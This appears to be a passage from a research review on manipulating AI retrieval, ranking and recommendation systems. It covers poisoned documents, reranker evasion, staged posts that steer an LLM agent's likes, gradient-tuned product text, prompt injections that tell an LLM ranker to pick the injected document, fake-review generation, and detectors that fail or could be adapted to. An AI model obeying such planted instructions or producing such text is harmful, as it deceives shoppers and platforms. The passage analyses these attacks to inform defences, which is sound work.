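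The text written to hide the documents made them easier to find on all seven retrievers, presumably because it repeated words related to the question. Hostile reviews may likewise make a product easier to retrieve. An attacker who wants to keep a product from being retrieved therefore needs optimisation more than one who wants to promote it.

Reversing the method to promote a document barely worked. Li and colleagues tried to get one random economics document retrieved for every economics question, and the share of those questions for which it ranked in the top 50 rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. They don't expect the method to help a document that is already relevant, as a seller's usually is.

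### What a reranker changes

A reranker reads the request and each retrieved text together, while an embedding retriever only compares two vectors. Text tuned to produce the right vector may therefore look less relevant to the reranker. In Qian's test, adding a small reranker lowered the rate at which planted documents appeared in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%, and attack success from 57.5% to 46.8%. Adding hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching, lowered them further to 67.3% and 41.5%. Larger rerankers helped a little more than the small one.

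The attacker can also optimise text for the reranker. When the optimisation included the reranker's scores, retrieval recovered from 73.2% to 79.4%, and the time needed for each document rose from 15 minutes to 42. The attacker knew which family of rerankers the system used, and Qian didn't test the adapted attack on any other family.

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (ICML 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It reports that reranking makes older attacks much weaker, but that a new method gets past reranking with very small changes to the text, sometimes with only one planted document.

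Reranking doesn't help when an attacker wants to hide a document, because the reranker can't restore a text that the retriever never passed on. Li and colleagues tested two retriever-reranker pairs on the four subjects. With 50 documents passed to the reranker, nDCG fell in all eight cases, though the largest drop was only from 0.230 to 0.200.

### Posts that use a feed's memory of likes

In the attacks so far, the planted text has to match the request on its own. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) studies a feed in which earlier poisoned posts help later ones. The experiments use OASIS, a simulated social network, where a language-model agent reads the feed and likes posts on a user's behalf rather than acting as the recommender.

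The feed scores each post by its similarity to the user's profile, and raises the score if the post resembles the last five posts the user liked:

$$s(u,p)=\text{sim}(u,p)\left(1+\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{L}}\text{sim}(p,q)\right)$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the set of recently liked posts. In each round, the system takes the 100 best-scoring posts and shows ten of them at random.

Suppose the hundredth-best genuine post has a similarity of 0.80 to the user, and a poisoned post has 0.70. Before any likes, the poisoned post misses the pool. Now suppose the agent has liked five posts almost identical to the poisoned one. Its score becomes $0.70\times(1+1)=1.40$. If genuine posts are scattered evenly around the user's profile, as the researchers assume, the genuine post's similarity to the liked ones is about $0.80\times0.70=0.56$, and it scores $0.80\times1.56\approx1.25$. The poisoned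 post now gets in. Under the same assumptions, with a genuine cutoff of $\sigma_\star$, a poisoned post can stay in the pool if its similarity to the user is at least

$$\frac{\sigma_\star}{2-\sigma_\star^2}$$

For a cutoff of 0.80, that is about 0.59.

The agent has to like similar posts before this can happen, so the attacker writes posts in five stages and publishes them all at once. The first-stage posts match the user's biography closely, and each later stage matches it a little less while staying similar to the previous one. A typical sequence of target similarities is 0.87, 0.82, 0.78, 0.73 and 0.68. The attacker needs to know the biography.

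Xing and colleagues ran this for 50 user profiles against 2,000 genuine posts and 200 poisoned ones (9% of the total), with 40 poisoned posts per stage. Over 400 rounds, the stages appeared roughly in order. The average round in which stage-five posts first filled five of the ten places ranged from 179 to 247, depending on the agent's model. Between 48 and 68 of the poisoned posts entered the pool although they were not among the user's 100 best matches by profile alone, and the agents liked 32 to 57 of them.

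"Half the feed" was a peak, not a typical share. There were only 40 stage-five posts and the pool held 100, so on average they could fill at most four of the ten places. If 20 of them were in the pool, a random draw would show five or more about once in 40 rounds. Xing and colleagues don't give a number for the average share.

The study has no naive baseline, and its closest substitute doesn't keep the number of poisoned posts equal. When the attacker posted only the last stage, 40 of the 50 users still saw at least one of those posts, and with more stages all 50 did. Each stage added 40 posts, so the longer sequences also contained more poisoned text. Persuasive style mattered less than similarity. GPT-5.4-nano liked 9% to 14% of the poisoned posts it saw, depending on their style, and 12% of the genuine ones.

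The attack generally transferred between three embedding models, but Xing and colleagues found no consistent pattern in how well it transferred. It also worked on four other sets of about 2,500 posts, where stage five first made up half the feed between rounds 146 and 262. The attack weakened considerably when the researchers told the agent to prefer variety.

A shop that weights recent purchases heavily might have a similar weakness, but purchases cost money, so an attacker would find the first few harder to get. Writing 200 posts for one person's biography is also a poor method for a seller who wants thousands of customers.

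### Text aimed at the ranking model

RAF, the token-by-token method from *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, tunes text for the language model that ranks the items, without accounting for retrieval. In the main tests, it adds 30 tokens to a product description. For each position, it shortlists 512 tokens by their gradients, then scores each on how much it would raise the chance that the model names the target product first and how naturally it would follow the existing text.

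The researchers compared RAF with two older attacks at the same length and tuned each method with the same number of trials. They also shuffled the candidate products, whereas the earlier tests had always put the target last. These are the target's average ranks over books, cameras and coffee machines, where lower is better:

| Ranking model | RAF | StealthRank | Kumar and Lakkaraju |
|---|---|---|---|
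| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.69 | 6.41 | 6.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.18 | 5.60 | 5.68 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3.84 | 5.96 | 6.38 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.91 | 4.67 | 6.42 |

In a list of ten products, an untouched description should have an average rank of 5.5, so the older attacks mostly did no better than adding nothing. The researchers assumed this baseline and didn't measure it. One of their camera examples starts in eleventh place, so some lists were probably longer and the true baseline slightly above 5.5. Even so, RAF moved products up by about two places, while Kumar and Lakkaraju's optimised text lost its apparent advantage when the lists were shuffled.

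Fluent text that wasn't tuned for ranking averaged 5.81 on Llama, so extra length alone didn't help. Text tuned only for ranking, not readability, averaged 5.01, worse than RAF's 3.69. The researchers suggest that without the readability target, the search jumps between very different tokens and has trouble converging.

RAF transferred well between small open models. Camera descriptions tuned on Llama averaged between 3.32 and 3.92 on the other three. But the average was 5.76 on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the researchers don't claim that the method works reliably on closed models.

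An attacker can also write a plain instruction to the ranking model without optimising the wording. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one kind of instruction that tells the model to choose the document containing it, and another that redefines what counts as relevant. Among the models they tested, which included Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1-mini, larger ones were generally more vulnerable. The exception was Flan-T5, which strongly resisted the instructions. It is a small, older model with one component that reads the whole input and another that writes the answer.

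A high success rate in this study didn't always mean much damage to the ranking. In one test, the model compared a few documents, and the attack succeeded if the model switched to the one with the instruction. If that document was about as relevant as the others, the user lost little. To measure the damage, Yin and colleagues put instructions in every irrelevant candidate at once. That estimates what a platform would lose if many sellers cheated, but a single seller's gain could be different.

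The finding about larger models doesn't hold for every newer system. A planted purchase command that worked on Gemini-3-pro's predecessor failed on Gemini-3-pro, and planted instructions backfired on two Claude models.

### When crafting is worth the effort

A seller targeting one predictable request, such as "best kettle for hard water", has little reason to optimise the text. Copying the phrase into the description takes almost no effort, and many honest sellers already do it. A surrogate retriever is more useful when shoppers phrase the request in dozens of ways, because the seller can test each draft against all of them and keep the one retrieved for the most phrasings.

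Qian didn't test an unfamiliar retriever and a reranker together, though most sellers face both. If the two losses were independent, about 56% of the tuned documents would still reach the top ten, down from 84.6%. Adding hybrid search would lower that to about 51%. These are rough estimates for an attacker who knows the question, so they are probably too high for a seller who doesn't.

The case for crafting text for the retriever is weaker when the attack targets many users with different tastes. Even tags chosen for each film, rather than from one shared pool, failed to promote obscure films. The largest gains came from the 2024 title edits, which the attacker refined by querying the recommender, though that system had no separate text store. A seller who can query the real shop may therefore learn more from its answers than from any surrogate.

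## Can readers or filters recognise the planted text?

People and general-purpose language models did no better than guessing when asked to pick out machine-written reviews. Detectors trained on labelled examples do better, but they raise many false alarms when fakes are rare. Two detectors published in 2026 were not tested against attackers who had adapted to them.

### What "stealthy" measures

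Papers often describe these attacks as stealthy or imperceptible, and usually support the claim by limiting the edit or scoring the text. Nazary and colleagues told their model to change at most 10% of a description. PUDA rejects a title whose similarity to the original is below 0.90, and Qian's method discards versions to which GPT-2 assigns too low a probability.

These checks measure how much the text has changed or how naturally it reads, not whether anyone would notice the change. Suppose a kettle's 60-word description includes the sentence "It does not switch itself off". Deleting "not" changes less than 2% of the words and probably has little effect on the embedding, but anyone who owns the kettle would know the new sentence is false. A complete rewrite that keeps every fact would exceed a 10% limit on changed words, but no shopper would object to it.

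Whether planted text is recognised also depends on who is looking. A shopper sees only the finished description, while a moderator may be able to compare it with the old version. A rival seller knows which claims about their own product are false. Reviews that seem plausible individually can also look odd together, as they would on Zendel and colleagues' pages, where every planted review recommended the same company.

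*A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection* (Kostin, Díaz García and Gutiérrez-Batista, 2026) summarises two earlier tests of how well people and trained classifiers recognise fake reviews. In a 2011 study of hotel reviews, people were right about 50% of the time and a classifier about 90%. In a 2022 study of Amazon reviews, with fakes written by older models such as GPT-2, the figures were 55% and 97%.

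### 288 people and seven models

*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* repeated the comparison with a stronger generator. The researchers took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 fake ones. They based o1's instructions on their study of thousands of real reviews, telling it, for example, to vary the length, mention past experiences and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews.

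The researchers recruited 300 UK adults, representative of the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and kept the 288 with complete data. Each participant saw the 50 reviews one at a time, with the product's details, and marked each as human-written or AI-generated. Seven language models, all highly ranked in March 2025, each did the same task three times.

| | Real reviews recognised | Fake reviews caught |
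|---|---|---|
| People | 65.8% | 35.8% |
| ChatGPT-o1 | 100% | 1.3% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 89.3% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 86.7% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.0% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 30.7% |

People were right 50.8% of the time at telling real reviews from fake ones, and the models between 35.6% and 50.0%. The 35.6% is Gemma's, and it doesn't fit Gemma's two rates in the table, which average 43%. The researchers write that people were better at recognising real reviews, but people also called 64.2% of the fakes real. They answered "real" about two-thirds of the time, whether the review was real or fake. Their confidence averaged 67, well above their accuracy, and participants who were more confident or more familiar with language models were no more accurate.

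People distrusted praise, so among reviews with high star ratings they caught more of the fakes but also rejected more of the real ones. Fake complaints were more likely to pass, which matters for hostile reviews because an invented safety hazard is a complaint. The models tended to accept longer reviews as real, which an attacker can easily exploit.

The test covered one generator, one product category and only 50 reviews, and all seven models now have successors. It also measured whether reviews could be identified as written by a person or a language model, which doesn't show whether they were true, since a customer can use a language model to describe a real experience and people can invent experiences without any help.

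### A trained detector and its false alarms

Kostin and colleagues' detector first uses a classifier to estimate the probability that a review is fake. The system accepts the estimate if it is below 0.3 or above 0.7. Otherwise it retrieves the 20 most similar reviews from a store of about 769,000 Yelp reviews, each labelled genuine or fake. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B then classifies the review using the share of those 20 labelled fake, the text of the closest three and the classifier's estimate. The labels come from Yelp's own filter, so a "fake" label means that Yelp filtered the review out, which doesn't prove that it is fake.

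Kostin and colleagues trained the classifier on hotel and restaurant reviews, then tested it on the Amazon reviews from the 2022 study, about half of which were machine-written. It caught 42% of the fakes. After further training on 2,264 labelled reviews from the same collection, it caught 92%, and 88% of the reviews it flagged were fake. The researchers don't state a false-alarm rate, but these figures imply that it flagged about one genuine review in eight.

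That rate would be a serious problem on a site with fewer fakes. If $\pi$ is the share of reviews that are fake, $r$ the share of fakes the detector catches and $f$ the share of genuine reviews it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged reviews that are really fake is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

With recall $r=0.92$ and false-positive rate $f=0.125$, precision is 88% when half the reviews are fake. When 10% are fake, precision falls to 45%, so most of the flagged reviews would be genuine.

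Kostin and colleagues also ran a hotel test in which about one review in ten was fake. Their published rates fit a test set of 1,200 reviews with 132 fakes, which gives these counts after the extra training:

| | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Genuine reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 81 | 51 | 299 |
| Classifier, retrieved reviews and Llama | 44 | 88 | 81 |

The full system has a false-alarm rate of 7.6%, compared with 28% for the classifier alone, but it misses two-thirds of the fakes. Kostin and colleagues conclude that it shouldn't run unsupervised in such conditions. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether a stricter threshold on the classifier would have done as well as adding the language model.

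Removing only a third of the planted reviews would probably do little to protect a recommender, as the jeep-tour test suggested.

None of the three test scenarios includes an attacker who adapts, but the instructions to Llama suggest how one might. They describe fake reviews as generic and promotional, and genuine ones as imperfect and based on experience. *Hidden Persuaders* asked o1 for those same signs of authenticity, including typos and personal memories. This would help an attacker only with reviews that the classifier is unsure about, because only those go to Llama.

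### Fake reviews modelled on real ones

In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker, rather than the recommender, uses retrieval. The attack, RAGAN, creates fake customer accounts with ratings and a written review for each rated product. The recommenders it attacks have no text store. Three (WRMF, NCF and LightGCN) learn only from ratings, and two (DeepCoNN and DeepCoNN++) also learn from reviews, so the fake accounts affect them through training.

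RAGAN builds each fake account from a few ratings by real customers who bought products similar to the target, then adds a top rating for the target. To write each review, it collects real reviews with the same star rating from products with similar pictures. It picks three informative ones by different customers and gives them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as examples. A randomly chosen instruction sets the style, such as that of a price-conscious shopper.

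Two other models give feedback during training. One, a copy of a review-based recommender, estimates how well the fake accounts promote the target. The other, called the guardian, classifies accounts as fake or real, and the attack learns to produce fake accounts that the guardian classifies as real.

The table shows how often the target reached the top ten of users who hadn't already rated it. There are 3% as many fake accounts as real users. R-Trojan is the same group's earlier attack, which used GPT-2 to write its reviews.

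| R-Trojan / RAGAN, in percent | Musical instruments | Car products | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (ratings) | 55 / 63 | 27 / 32 | 19 / 25 |
| NCF (ratings) | 34 / 42 | 27 / 31 | 17 / 20 |
| LightGCN (ratings) | 19 / 26 | 15 / 21 | 9 / 13 |
| DeepCoNN (reviews) | 40 / 56 | 28 / 46 | 20 / 26 |
| DeepCoNN++ (reviews) | 58 / 74 | 45 / 63 | 33 / 45 |

Without an attack, neither review-based recommender put the target in any user's top ten. The DeepCoNN++ figures are the least realistic, because the attacker trained against that model. Some of the effect comes from the number of fake accounts alone. On the musical instruments data, fake accounts with random ratings and no reviews got the target into 26% of the WRMF lists.

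Better reviews made the attack more effective. When Yang and colleagues removed the retrieved examples, the hit rate on DeepCoNN for musical instruments fell from 56% to 41%, about the same as R-Trojan's. The hit rate on WRMF also fell, from 63% to 56%, although WRMF doesn't use reviews. The better text presumably improved the feedback that the attack uses to choose its ratings.

There is much less evidence for stealth. Yang and colleagues report no detection rate, either for an outside detector or for people. They plot the guardian's representations of real and fake accounts in two dimensions, and the two groups overlap. But the attack was trained to fool that same guardian, so the overlap doesn't show that a different detector would fail to tell them apart.

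The new reviews also have lower reported perplexity than R-Trojan's, which means that a language model can predict their words more easily. This is reasonable evidence that the writing is fluent, but poor evidence of stealth, because machine-written text tends to be predictable and some detectors use that predictability to identify it.

A published example suggests that readers might be better at spotting RAGAN's reviews than the o1 reviews. RAGAN's five-star review of a guitar stand is about 140 words long, praises one feature after another and ends by highly recommending the product. The real Amazon kitchen reviews in the *Hidden Persuaders* sample averaged 30 words, and participants in that study distrusted polished praise. The detector from Kostin and colleagues might do worse, at least on borderline cases, because it counts similar genuine reviews as evidence of authenticity and RAGAN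 bases its text on such reviews.

### Signals outside the text

An operator might catch RAGAN from a jump in a product's review count, without reading the reviews. On the musical-instruments data, fake accounts equal to 3% of users come to about 43, and each one gives the target five stars. The average product there has 11 reviews, so an average target would jump to 54. The guardian judges one account at a time, so it can't detect the jump. With fake accounts equal to 0.5% of users, about seven, the jump would stand out much less, and RAGAN still got the target into 33% of DeepCoNN's top-ten lists.

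Researchers have long studied reviewer behaviour. According to Kostin and colleagues, Jindal and Liu searched 5.8 million Amazon reviews in 2008 for near-identical reviews by the same person or about the same product. Their text-only method had an area under the ROC curve of 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Hidden Persuaders* argues that review sites should verify purchases instead of trying to judge the text. It notes that watermarks, hidden statistical marks in machine-written text, don't yet work on anything as short as a review. Verification makes each fake review cost money, but a seller who buys their own product gets most of it back. Someone posting a hostile review has to buy from the business they are attacking.

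Neither kind of signal establishes whether a claim is true, since a customer with a verified purchase can still invent a hazard. Behavioural checks also raise false alarms. For example, a kettle that appears on television may get 40 enthusiastic reviews in a week from people who have never reviewed anything before.

A shop can also check a seller's description by comparing each new version with the old one, but it usually has no earlier version of a page on another website.

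### Pages rewritten to be cited

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes GEO Defender, which tries to protect AI search engines from pages rewritten to attract citations. The test uses general web questions, not a recommender. Each question comes with ten web pages, one of which the researchers rewrote with one of seven published optimisation methods. The rewritten page contains no instructions and is meant to keep the original facts, so checking facts or looking for commands does not detect it.

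The defence first retrains a small reranker to rank the original page and other relevant pages above the rewritten one. The language model then receives the top five pages, along with written guidance on which sources to rely on. Another model drafts that guidance by comparing answers that avoided the rewritten page with answers that didn't. The reranker's training and the guidance are both based on only 36 examples.

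The researchers tested it on 616 cases with each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. An attack succeeds if the answer uses the rewritten page as a source. The last column compares the use of untouched pages with their use in answers to the same question when no page was rewritten.

| Average over five models | Attack success | Use of untouched pages |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.3% | 87.8% |
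| Perplexity filter | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning to the model | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The perplexity filter, which removes pages whose text is unusually predictable or surprising to a language model, made almost no difference. Passing such a filter is therefore weak evidence that an attack is hard to detect.

The last column adds up the use of all the untouched pages, and for Claude Opus 4.8 it exceeds 100%. It isn't a false-alarm rate, because heavier use of one page can hide the loss of another. It also doesn't show what happens to an honest page with plenty of statistics and citations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that good pages share these features, and that manipulation differs from optimisation in intent, not mechanism. A filter can't detect intent, so it might demote both manipulators and sellers who publish clear, well-sourced specifications.

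The main results also don't include how often the models used the chosen page before anyone rewrote it. If they had used it in 30% of answers, a rate of 6% would leave the page worse off than before the rewrite, rather than just cancel its unfair gain.

Four of the seven rewriting methods were not used to build GEO Defender, and it worked against those too, though less consistently against two of them. But these methods were designed to do well in search engines without this defence. GEO Defender's code is public, so an attacker could score drafts against it and keep those that pass. When Qian's attacker did something similar with a reranker, it recovered about half of the retrieval success lost to the reranker.
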